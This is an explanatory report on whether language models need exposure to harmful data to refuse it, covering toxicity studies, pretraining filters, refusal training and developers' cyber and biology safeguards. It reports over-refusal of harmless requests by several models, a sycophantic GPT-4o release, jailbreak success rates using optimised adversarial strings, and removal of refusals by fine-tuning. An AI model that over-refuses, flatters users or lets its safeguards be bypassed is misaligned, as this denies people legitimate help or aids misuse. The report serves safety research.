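Before treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. Preference training lowered its toxicity score by 22 points and the clean model's by less than 3, leaving the 4chan model less toxic. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, gave the 4chan model an advantage of less than 2 points, perhaps partly because the examples were general instructions and code that didn't focus particularly on toxicity.

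Steering shifted the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity as the model generated text. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity in the 4chan model, but it raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23 (perplexity from about 14 to 25), making the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering is better evidence for the researchers' case. It made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean one, and it harmed text prediction far less. The advantage was smaller on prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, where weak steering of the 4chan model gave about the same toxicity as medium steering of the clean one (20.1 and 20.4), with losses of 2.65 and 2.72.

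Toxicity did not keep falling as the share of 4chan text grew. With steering, it was lowest at 10% and rose beyond that. After preference training, the Toxigen score rose from 26.9 at 15% to 29.3 at 20%, still well below the clean model's. The best share may differ for larger models, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment.

They also attacked the models with strings of characters optimised to break safeguards, using 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests for the clean model and 82% for the 4chan model. With strong steering, these rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The 7.5-point gap between the steered models is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

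The study supports adding toxic text more directly than it supports leaving ordinary web text unfiltered, because few developers would find that a tenth of their data resembled 4chan. When such text made up 5% of the data, preference training improved the Toxigen score less than half as much as it did at 10%, and the researchers tested no smaller amounts.

### How many examples, and what kind?

Even if a model needs examples of harmful text, they do not have to be raw or numerous. Li and colleagues also tried two earlier methods that label each training sentence with its toxicity, and they added no 4chan text. These methods lowered the Toxigen score to 22.0 and 19.0, further than preference training did with 10% 4chan text, at about the same loss. But on *RealToxicityPrompts* they scored 28.3 and 30.1, against 13.0 for preference training, so neither approach was better on both tests.

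Refusal experiments also suggest that carefully chosen examples help. In *Safety Pretraining*, deleting harmful pages made refusals slightly less robust than not filtering at all, while replacing those pages with rewritten versions and model refusals increased robustness.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes a smaller intervention, which changed only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One version of the model finished on web text and another on safety material, and both then had the same post-training. The researchers measured how far refusals of harmful requests had eroded, with lower scores meaning less erosion. The version that finished on safety material scored lower both on AdvBench (7.2, compared with 11.8 for web text) and on the unsafe requests in XSTest (35.7, compared with 51.2).

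The safety collection held only 219 million tokens, and the model trained on it more than once. A single pass gave nearly the same benefit, with scores of 7.9 and 35.3. Some of the collection's harmful requests also appeared in a third test, so the researchers removed them from that test. The experiment does not separate the effect of seeing harmful requests from that of the other safety material. But it suggests that a developer could filter web data heavily and still supply useful examples near the end of pretraining.

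### Refusing a subject the model never learned

Rathi and Radford tested the argument on knowledge instead of toxicity. They took chat models with 1.8 billion parameters whose pretraining data had been filtered for medicine, along with an unfiltered baseline, and taught them all to refuse medical questions:

1. Fine-tune each model to give a one-sentence refusal to common health questions.
2. In the same training, give it normal answers to general requests from a dataset called Alpaca.
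3. Test it on new questions from both sets, with Claude Sonnet 4 judging which answers are refusals.
4. Repeat the training with three random seeds.

The model trained with token removal, which replaces medical tokens with placeholders, refused new health questions about twice as often as the baseline. It did not refuse noticeably more of the general requests. This suggests that a model does not have to know medicine to recognise medical questions, since otherwise the baseline should have done best. The model trained with loss masking, which leaves medical words readable but does not train the model to predict them, refused slightly fewer health questions than the baseline.

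Document filtering worked badly. The resulting model refused general requests almost as often as health questions, so it had not learned to distinguish them reliably. When the researchers trained the models to answer health questions with a single special refusal token instead of a sentence, this model refused few general requests, though it still did slightly worse than the baseline overall. The over-refusal therefore came partly from how the researchers taught the models to refuse.

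The result is more surprising given the gaps in these models' knowledge. Before refusal training, one filtered model attributed botulism, a type of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Such a model could hardly identify a dangerous question about botulism, yet models with similar gaps could learn to decline medical questions.

Rathi and Radford attribute this to the models learning to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. A model trained with token removal has hardly ever seen the word "botulism", so the word produces unusual activations that refusal training can use as a signal. Insults don't produce this signal because their words are familiar from harmless text, and the studies of toxicity suggest that seeing examples of toxic text helps in that case.

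The differences between the filters fit this explanation. Loss masking lets the model read medical words as context, so the words are partly familiar to it. Document filtering leaves medical words in the many pages that fall below its threshold, which may make it harder for the model to tell unfamiliar text from familiar text. But Rathi and Radford did not directly test whether unfamiliarity caused the refusals.

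Linear probes on the models' activations, trained with labelled text, could distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well in filtered models as in the baseline, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This suggests that developers of closed models whose safeguards use the model's activations can filter a subject out of the training data and still detect questions about it.

A model that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar might also refuse harmless questions about an obscure language or a rare craft. The general requests in the experiment were probably too ordinary to reveal this, and they did not include a separate set of biology questions, the kind most easily confused with medical ones.

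### Telling one part of a subject from another

A developer may want a model to answer questions about treating an infection but refuse questions about making a virus more transmissible. Both topics would be unfamiliar to a model that had learned no virology, so it could not use unfamiliarity to decide which questions to refuse.

Rathi and Radford tested a harmless version of this problem on much smaller models, with 61 million parameters. They trained linear probes to tell neurology papers from papers on infectious disease. The probes did substantially worse on models trained with token filtering than on the baseline or on models trained with document filtering. All the models were about equally good at separating either field from non-medical text. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering out several subjects does not allow fine control over them.

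For knowledge, the argument that a model must have seen harmful text to recognise it is strongest here. But a developer can filter only the dangerous part of a subject, if a classifier can find it. The model would still be trained on ordinary virology, for example, and the missing part might stand out as unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford removed the whole of medicine, so their experiment does not test this narrower filtering.

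### Does knowing more make refusals more precise?

*Mark, Don't Erase* tests how precisely a model refuses after Token Inoculation, which trains it to give hazardous answers after a special token and refuse when the token is absent. On 166 multiple-choice questions about harmless virology, the Token Inoculation model refused 33, while a model given ordinary refusal training without the hazardous answers refused 97.

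Both models started from the same chat model, Qwen2.5-14B, which already knew a good deal of biology, so knowledge from pretraining was not enough for precise refusals. The researchers think practising the hazardous answers helped because the model learned to base its refusals on the answer it would otherwise give. When they mapped the models' activations, 43% of the virology questions fell within the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. Ordinary refusal training placed the refusal boundary through this overlap, whereas Token Inoculation moved it to the edge of the hazardous questions.

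They then ran a randomised experiment to test whether more hazardous knowledge makes refusals more precise. They varied the share of hazardous training questions that came with correct answers, using five levels from 30% to 100%, and kept the refusals and harmless examples the same. They trained five models at each level and measured

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions).

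Selectivity is 0 for a model that refuses both kinds of question equally often and 1 for a model that refuses only hazardous questions. The refusal rates reported earlier for open-ended questions give Token Inoculation a selectivity of 1 − 30.1/87.9, or 0.66, compared with 0.49 for ordinary refusal training.

*Mark, Don't Erase* measures how much hazardous knowledge each model retained by the model's accuracy on hazardous questions with the special token present. Across 24 models, those that retained more knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54 (1 would mean the two orderings match exactly). In a version with answers several sentences long, the correlation was 0.68 across 15 models.

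This is the most direct evidence that knowledge helps a model refuse precisely, but randomisation supports the claim less firmly than it might seem. The researchers randomly assigned the share of correct answers, but the main correlation uses the knowledge each model ended up with, which may depend on other things that also affect refusals. In the version with longer answers, the correlation with the assigned share was lower, at 0.52, and only just statistically significant.

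Besides reducing a model's knowledge, training on many wrong answers gives it a confusing signal about which answers belong with which questions, and this alone could make its refusals less precise. The researchers also excluded one of the original 25 models under a rule based on refusal rates, which are part of the outcome they were measuring. One exclusion is unlikely to have produced the whole correlation, but a rule that didn't use refusal rates would have been safer.

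The experiment also covers only one chat model, which had learned biology before the experiment began. Every version had therefore been trained on the subject, and some were just trained on more correct answers than others. The results cannot show how precisely a model would refuse if it had never been trained on the hazardous material.

### How the answer depends on the harm

The evidence that exposure helps is strongest for toxic language. Filtering makes models worse at detecting it, especially in hard cases, and some toxic pretraining data can make later training more effective. Exposure may also help keep models from imitating misbehaving AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a model whose training data included text about such AI throughout training behaved better after post-training than the unfiltered model. But exposure also makes the base model more toxic, so it suits only developers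 who will follow it with effective post-training.

If a model has no need to discuss any part of a subject, it does not seem to need exposure to that subject to refuse it. The model can learn to refuse the subject because it is unfamiliar, and if a refusal fails, the model has little knowledge to reveal. The filtering method matters, however. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, removing tokens made refusals easier to teach, while filtering out documents made them harder to teach.

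The hardest subjects are those in which some questions are dangerous and others are useful. Knowing the subject probably helps a model tell them apart, although it may also need training to do so. A developer that keeps its model's weights private can leave the knowledge in the model and use classifiers as a second check. With an open-weight model, precise refusals help ordinary users but do little against an attacker, who can remove them by fine-tuning and then use whatever knowledge the model has.

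No experiment described here compares the two strategies in this case. A suitable test would be to train one model on all of virology and another on virology without its most dangerous parts, then give both the same refusal training. If the filtered model refused more of the harmless virology questions, or answered more of the dangerous ones, that would be good evidence that a model has to learn dangerous material to refuse it precisely.

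## What do developers do, and what does each strategy cost?

The companies that train the largest models use both strategies but publish much more about the safeguards they add after pretraining than about the text they filter out. Their choices depend partly on whether they release the model's weights.

### Closed models

According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI used classifiers to filter out training data such as child sexual abuse material, hateful or violent content, and information relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It treated the filter as an additional layer of defence and did most of its effective testing and mitigation after pretraining, because filtering alone cannot deal with harms that depend on context.

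OpenAI's newer documents suggest the same priorities. Its public summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data, written for the EU's AI Act, mentions "safety filtering before training" without explaining what the filter removes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model focuses on later safeguards. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's risk framework. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening its protections against harmful cyber actions.

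Anthropic published its study of filtering weapons data in 2025. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 describes the company's data filtering only in general terms, mentioning methods such as deduplication and classification, so outsiders cannot tell from the card whether Anthropic applied the weapons filter it had studied. The card gives more detail about the safeguards around the finished model, which target misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

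### Open-weight models

A developer that releases a model's weights has more reason to filter, because users can switch off any classifier that comes with the model. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered out some CBRN data during pretraining, then taught the models to refuse unsafe requests by reasoning about a written policy. OpenAI acknowledged that malicious users could still fine-tune the models.

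Other accounts of open models are vaguer about weapons. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google reports "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data, followed by training on example answers and human feedback. Google's policies cover child abuse, personal information, hate speech, dangerous instructions and sexual content. The best public account of Meta's approach concerns Llama 3 (2024). *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites the Llama 3 paper for standard practices such as removing duplicates, personal information and websites with unsafe or adult content. Beam's developers have not yet added filters for individual harms.

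By contrast, the Chinese company Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners. By November 2026, Beam's developers were listing GLM-5.3 among the open models they used for comparison. Releasing a model in stages lets a developer see how people use it before the release becomes irreversible, but it does not limit what the model can do afterwards.

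### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most detailed account of a developer removing dangerous data from a leading open-weight model comes from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, published in October 2026, introduced the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. The model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

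Moonshot reported that its model steadily improved at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company increased post-training (summarised in Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the midtraining data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. For the open release, the company removed both and kept general coding tasks.

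Moonshot then measured the effect on an internal test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. With the software's protections switched on, it had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores shown in the table. The last column converts each score to a number of tasks out of 21.

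| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5 | 19 |

All four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21, so the test probably had 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it had 21, removing the data lowered the score by two tasks, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

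Even if the drop is real, people can read it in two ways. The sceptical reading is that filtering barely works for hacking. K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 points over K3 without the data removal and still gained 47.7 with it, so the filter prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. A model that can read a large program, write code and keep working through failed attempts may need little specialised security text. Anthropic similarly thinks Claude Sonnet 5's cyber skills probably come from general ability rather than targeted training. OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss failed hacking challenges mostly because of general weaknesses also fits this reading.

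The favourable reading is that the result understates what filtering can do. The unfiltered model was already close to the maximum score, which left little room for a difference to appear, and the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%. Allowing three attempts also narrows the gap. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a score of *s* after three attempts would mean a success rate per attempt of

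*q* = 1 − (1 − *s*)^(1/3),

which is 54% without the data removal and 43% with it.

Moonshot also filtered late. Maier mentions cuts only to midtraining and reinforcement learning, so K3's pretraining data may still have included security text. Rathi and Radford found that filtering works much less well when it starts late. The Kimi result is therefore weak evidence about filtering from the start, but it suggests that late filtering cannot make a strong coding model bad at hacking.

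According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company did not claim to have made the model harmless. It said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, for instance by letting organisations inspect old software that nobody else reviews. But an open and a closed model with the same score may pose different risks, because only the closed model's owner can block an attack or suspend an account.

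The company may also have had a legal motive. A week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws.

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that anyone could download the model's weights. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them at a time. No outside test of its hacking ability seems to have appeared by early December. Such a test could check the 81.0% figure, but checking the filter's effect would also require the version trained without the filter.

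The closest outside evidence is about K3, which government institutes in Britain and the United States tested in July for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that K3 did not refuse to help with exploits and offensive operations. If K3.1 Pro behaves the same way, users will not have to remove its refusals before using the ability that remains.

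### What filtering costs

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone who uses the model, including people with good reasons to want it. Security teams often write a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, which takes the same skill that Moonshot tried to reduce. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive work. The filtering that weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses also affects vaccine researchers, who need such predictions. The loss matters most to users without access to an unfiltered model, such as a clinic that runs an open-weight model on its own computers to keep patient records private.

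Filters are also hard to revise. If a developer decides that another topic is dangerous, it has to repeat pretraining to filter the topic out, whereas it can change a refusal policy or a run-time classifier without doing so. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that a filter has failed. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, repeating the training would have taken about 120 times as much computation as the filter. Removing too much takes much less computation to correct, because the developer can restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, just as an attacker can.

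Developers rarely publish details of their filters, so outsiders usually can't check any of this or work out why filtering succeeded in one study and failed in another. But if developers published everything, attackers could use the list of removed documents to find harmful material.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists shared filters for weapons-related text among its priorities. Developers could split the cost of building such a filter, and trusted auditors would have one system to examine instead of dozens. But all the developers who used it would miss the same documents, and whoever maintained it would decide what all of their models could learn.

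### Can the same tools serve censorship?

The method used to filter virology out of training data could also filter out political history. Ball and Hackemann argue that the methods developers use to make models safe work equally well for governments and companies that want to suppress information or manipulate opinion. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge those actors' decisions.

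Much of Ball and Hackemann's evidence comes from China. They cite press reports from 2024 that describe AI companies filtering out "problematic" information and compiling keywords that conflict with "core socialist values". The Communist Party's official newspaper developed its own training dataset. Regulators reportedly also require each developer to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and a separate set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the party. Ball and Hackemann also cite political pressure on American companies and Elon Musk's changes to the chatbot Grok.

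Censorship can spread to models whose developers never intended it. Western models censor some answers when people ask in Simplified Chinese. Ball and Hackemann attribute this to the Chinese government's influence over the text available in that language.

They rate pretraining filters as harder to misuse than post-training or run-time controls, because filtering requires access to the whole training process and a lot of computing power. Hidden instructions and run-time classifiers are much easier to change. But filtering has the deepest effect, and users may find it harder to notice. A refusal shows them that someone has decided to withhold an answer, while a model trained without any text about a massacre may give a vague or false account of it.

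One reply is that governments can already censor models easily with refusals and run-time classifiers, so abandoning research on weapons filters would do little to stop them. Another is that a filter for laboratory protocols removes material that very few people need, whereas political censorship removes facts that matter to every citizen. The second reply holds only if outsiders can confirm that the filter is as narrow as its developer claims, and at present they usually cannot. Ball and Hackemann want safety research to continue, and they call for better auditing, competition between models, public education, and more thought from researchers about how others could misuse their methods.

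Progress on tamper resistance would make political filtering harder to undo. People who download a politically filtered model can currently fine-tune it on the missing history or paste a document about it into the prompt. A method that prevented a terrorist from restoring a model's knowledge of virology could also prevent a dissident from restoring its knowledge of that history.

### What robustness after exposure costs

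Training a model to withstand harmful material also makes it refuse some harmless requests. In the developers' own test, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. The test covers sensitive subjects, so the share of harmless requests that go unanswered should be much lower in everyday use.

During Beam's training, reinforcement learning improved the safety-trained copy's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms, but reduced its answers to harmless ones by 10.5%. Merging that copy with one trained for general ability then reversed about half of the improvement in refusals and most of the drop in answers. In earlier experiments, increasing the safety-trained copy from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters nearly halved over-refusal, but also made the copy slightly worse at refusing harmful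 requests. Larger models may therefore reduce this trade-off without removing it.

The developer of a closed model can pass a suspicious question to a weaker model instead of refusing it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic switches Fable 5 users to Claude Opus 4.8 for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions. Users must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which could prevent people who handle confidential records from using the model.

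These safeguards also need ongoing work. Beam's developers trained a model, searched for prompts that made it give harmful answers or refuse harmless requests, added the successful prompts to the training data and repeated the process. Attackers keep looking for new methods after release. A developer that keeps its model closed can respond with an update or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when a version of GPT-4o turned out to be too sycophantic.

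The most serious drawback appears if someone steals a closed model. The thief no longer faces the run-time classifiers, which stay on the developer's servers, and can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning, then use everything the model learned in pretraining. A filtered model would be less useful to the thief, who would still have to restore the missing knowledge.

### A filtered model for the public and a full one for vetted users

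Developers could avoid some of these drawbacks by releasing a filtered model to the public and giving an unfiltered one to vetted users such as virologists and security teams, as Rathi and Radford imagined. A jailbreak of the public model would reveal less, and the specialists would keep the help they need. Gradient routing could spare developers the expense of a second training run.

Companies have adopted the tiers but not the filtered model. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* lists three programmes that reserve the strongest cyber capabilities for approved users: OpenAI's Daybreak, Anthropic's Glasswing and Google's access scheme for Flash Cyber. Anthropic gives Claude Mythos 5 only to Glasswing partners that defend critical software, and offers Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, but anyone who stole its weights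 would also have the capabilities of Mythos 5.

With one set of weights, the company has to train only one model, can move a customer between tiers immediately, and can relax a classifier that blocks too much biology. A filtered public model would fix what is excluded when training begins, but it would better protect against jailbreaks and theft of the public version. The full model would still be a target for theft.

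Both arrangements require the company to decide whom to trust. A programme for organisations that defend critical software may exclude an independent researcher or a hospital with one technician, even though they face the same attacks. Moonshot's argument for open weights is strongest for these users, because they can download an open-weight model without anyone's approval.

No developer seems to have announced a service that pairs a filtered public model with an unfiltered one for vetted users. Moonshot has come closest by training K3.1 Pro both with and without the security data, but it has described the unfiltered version only as a comparison. An open-weight developer could publish the filtered weights and keep the unfiltered model on its own servers for vetted users. Moonshot's results suggest that the two models would be too similar in hacking ability for this to achieve much. This looks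 more promising for biology, where filtering has removed a larger share of the dangerous knowledge.
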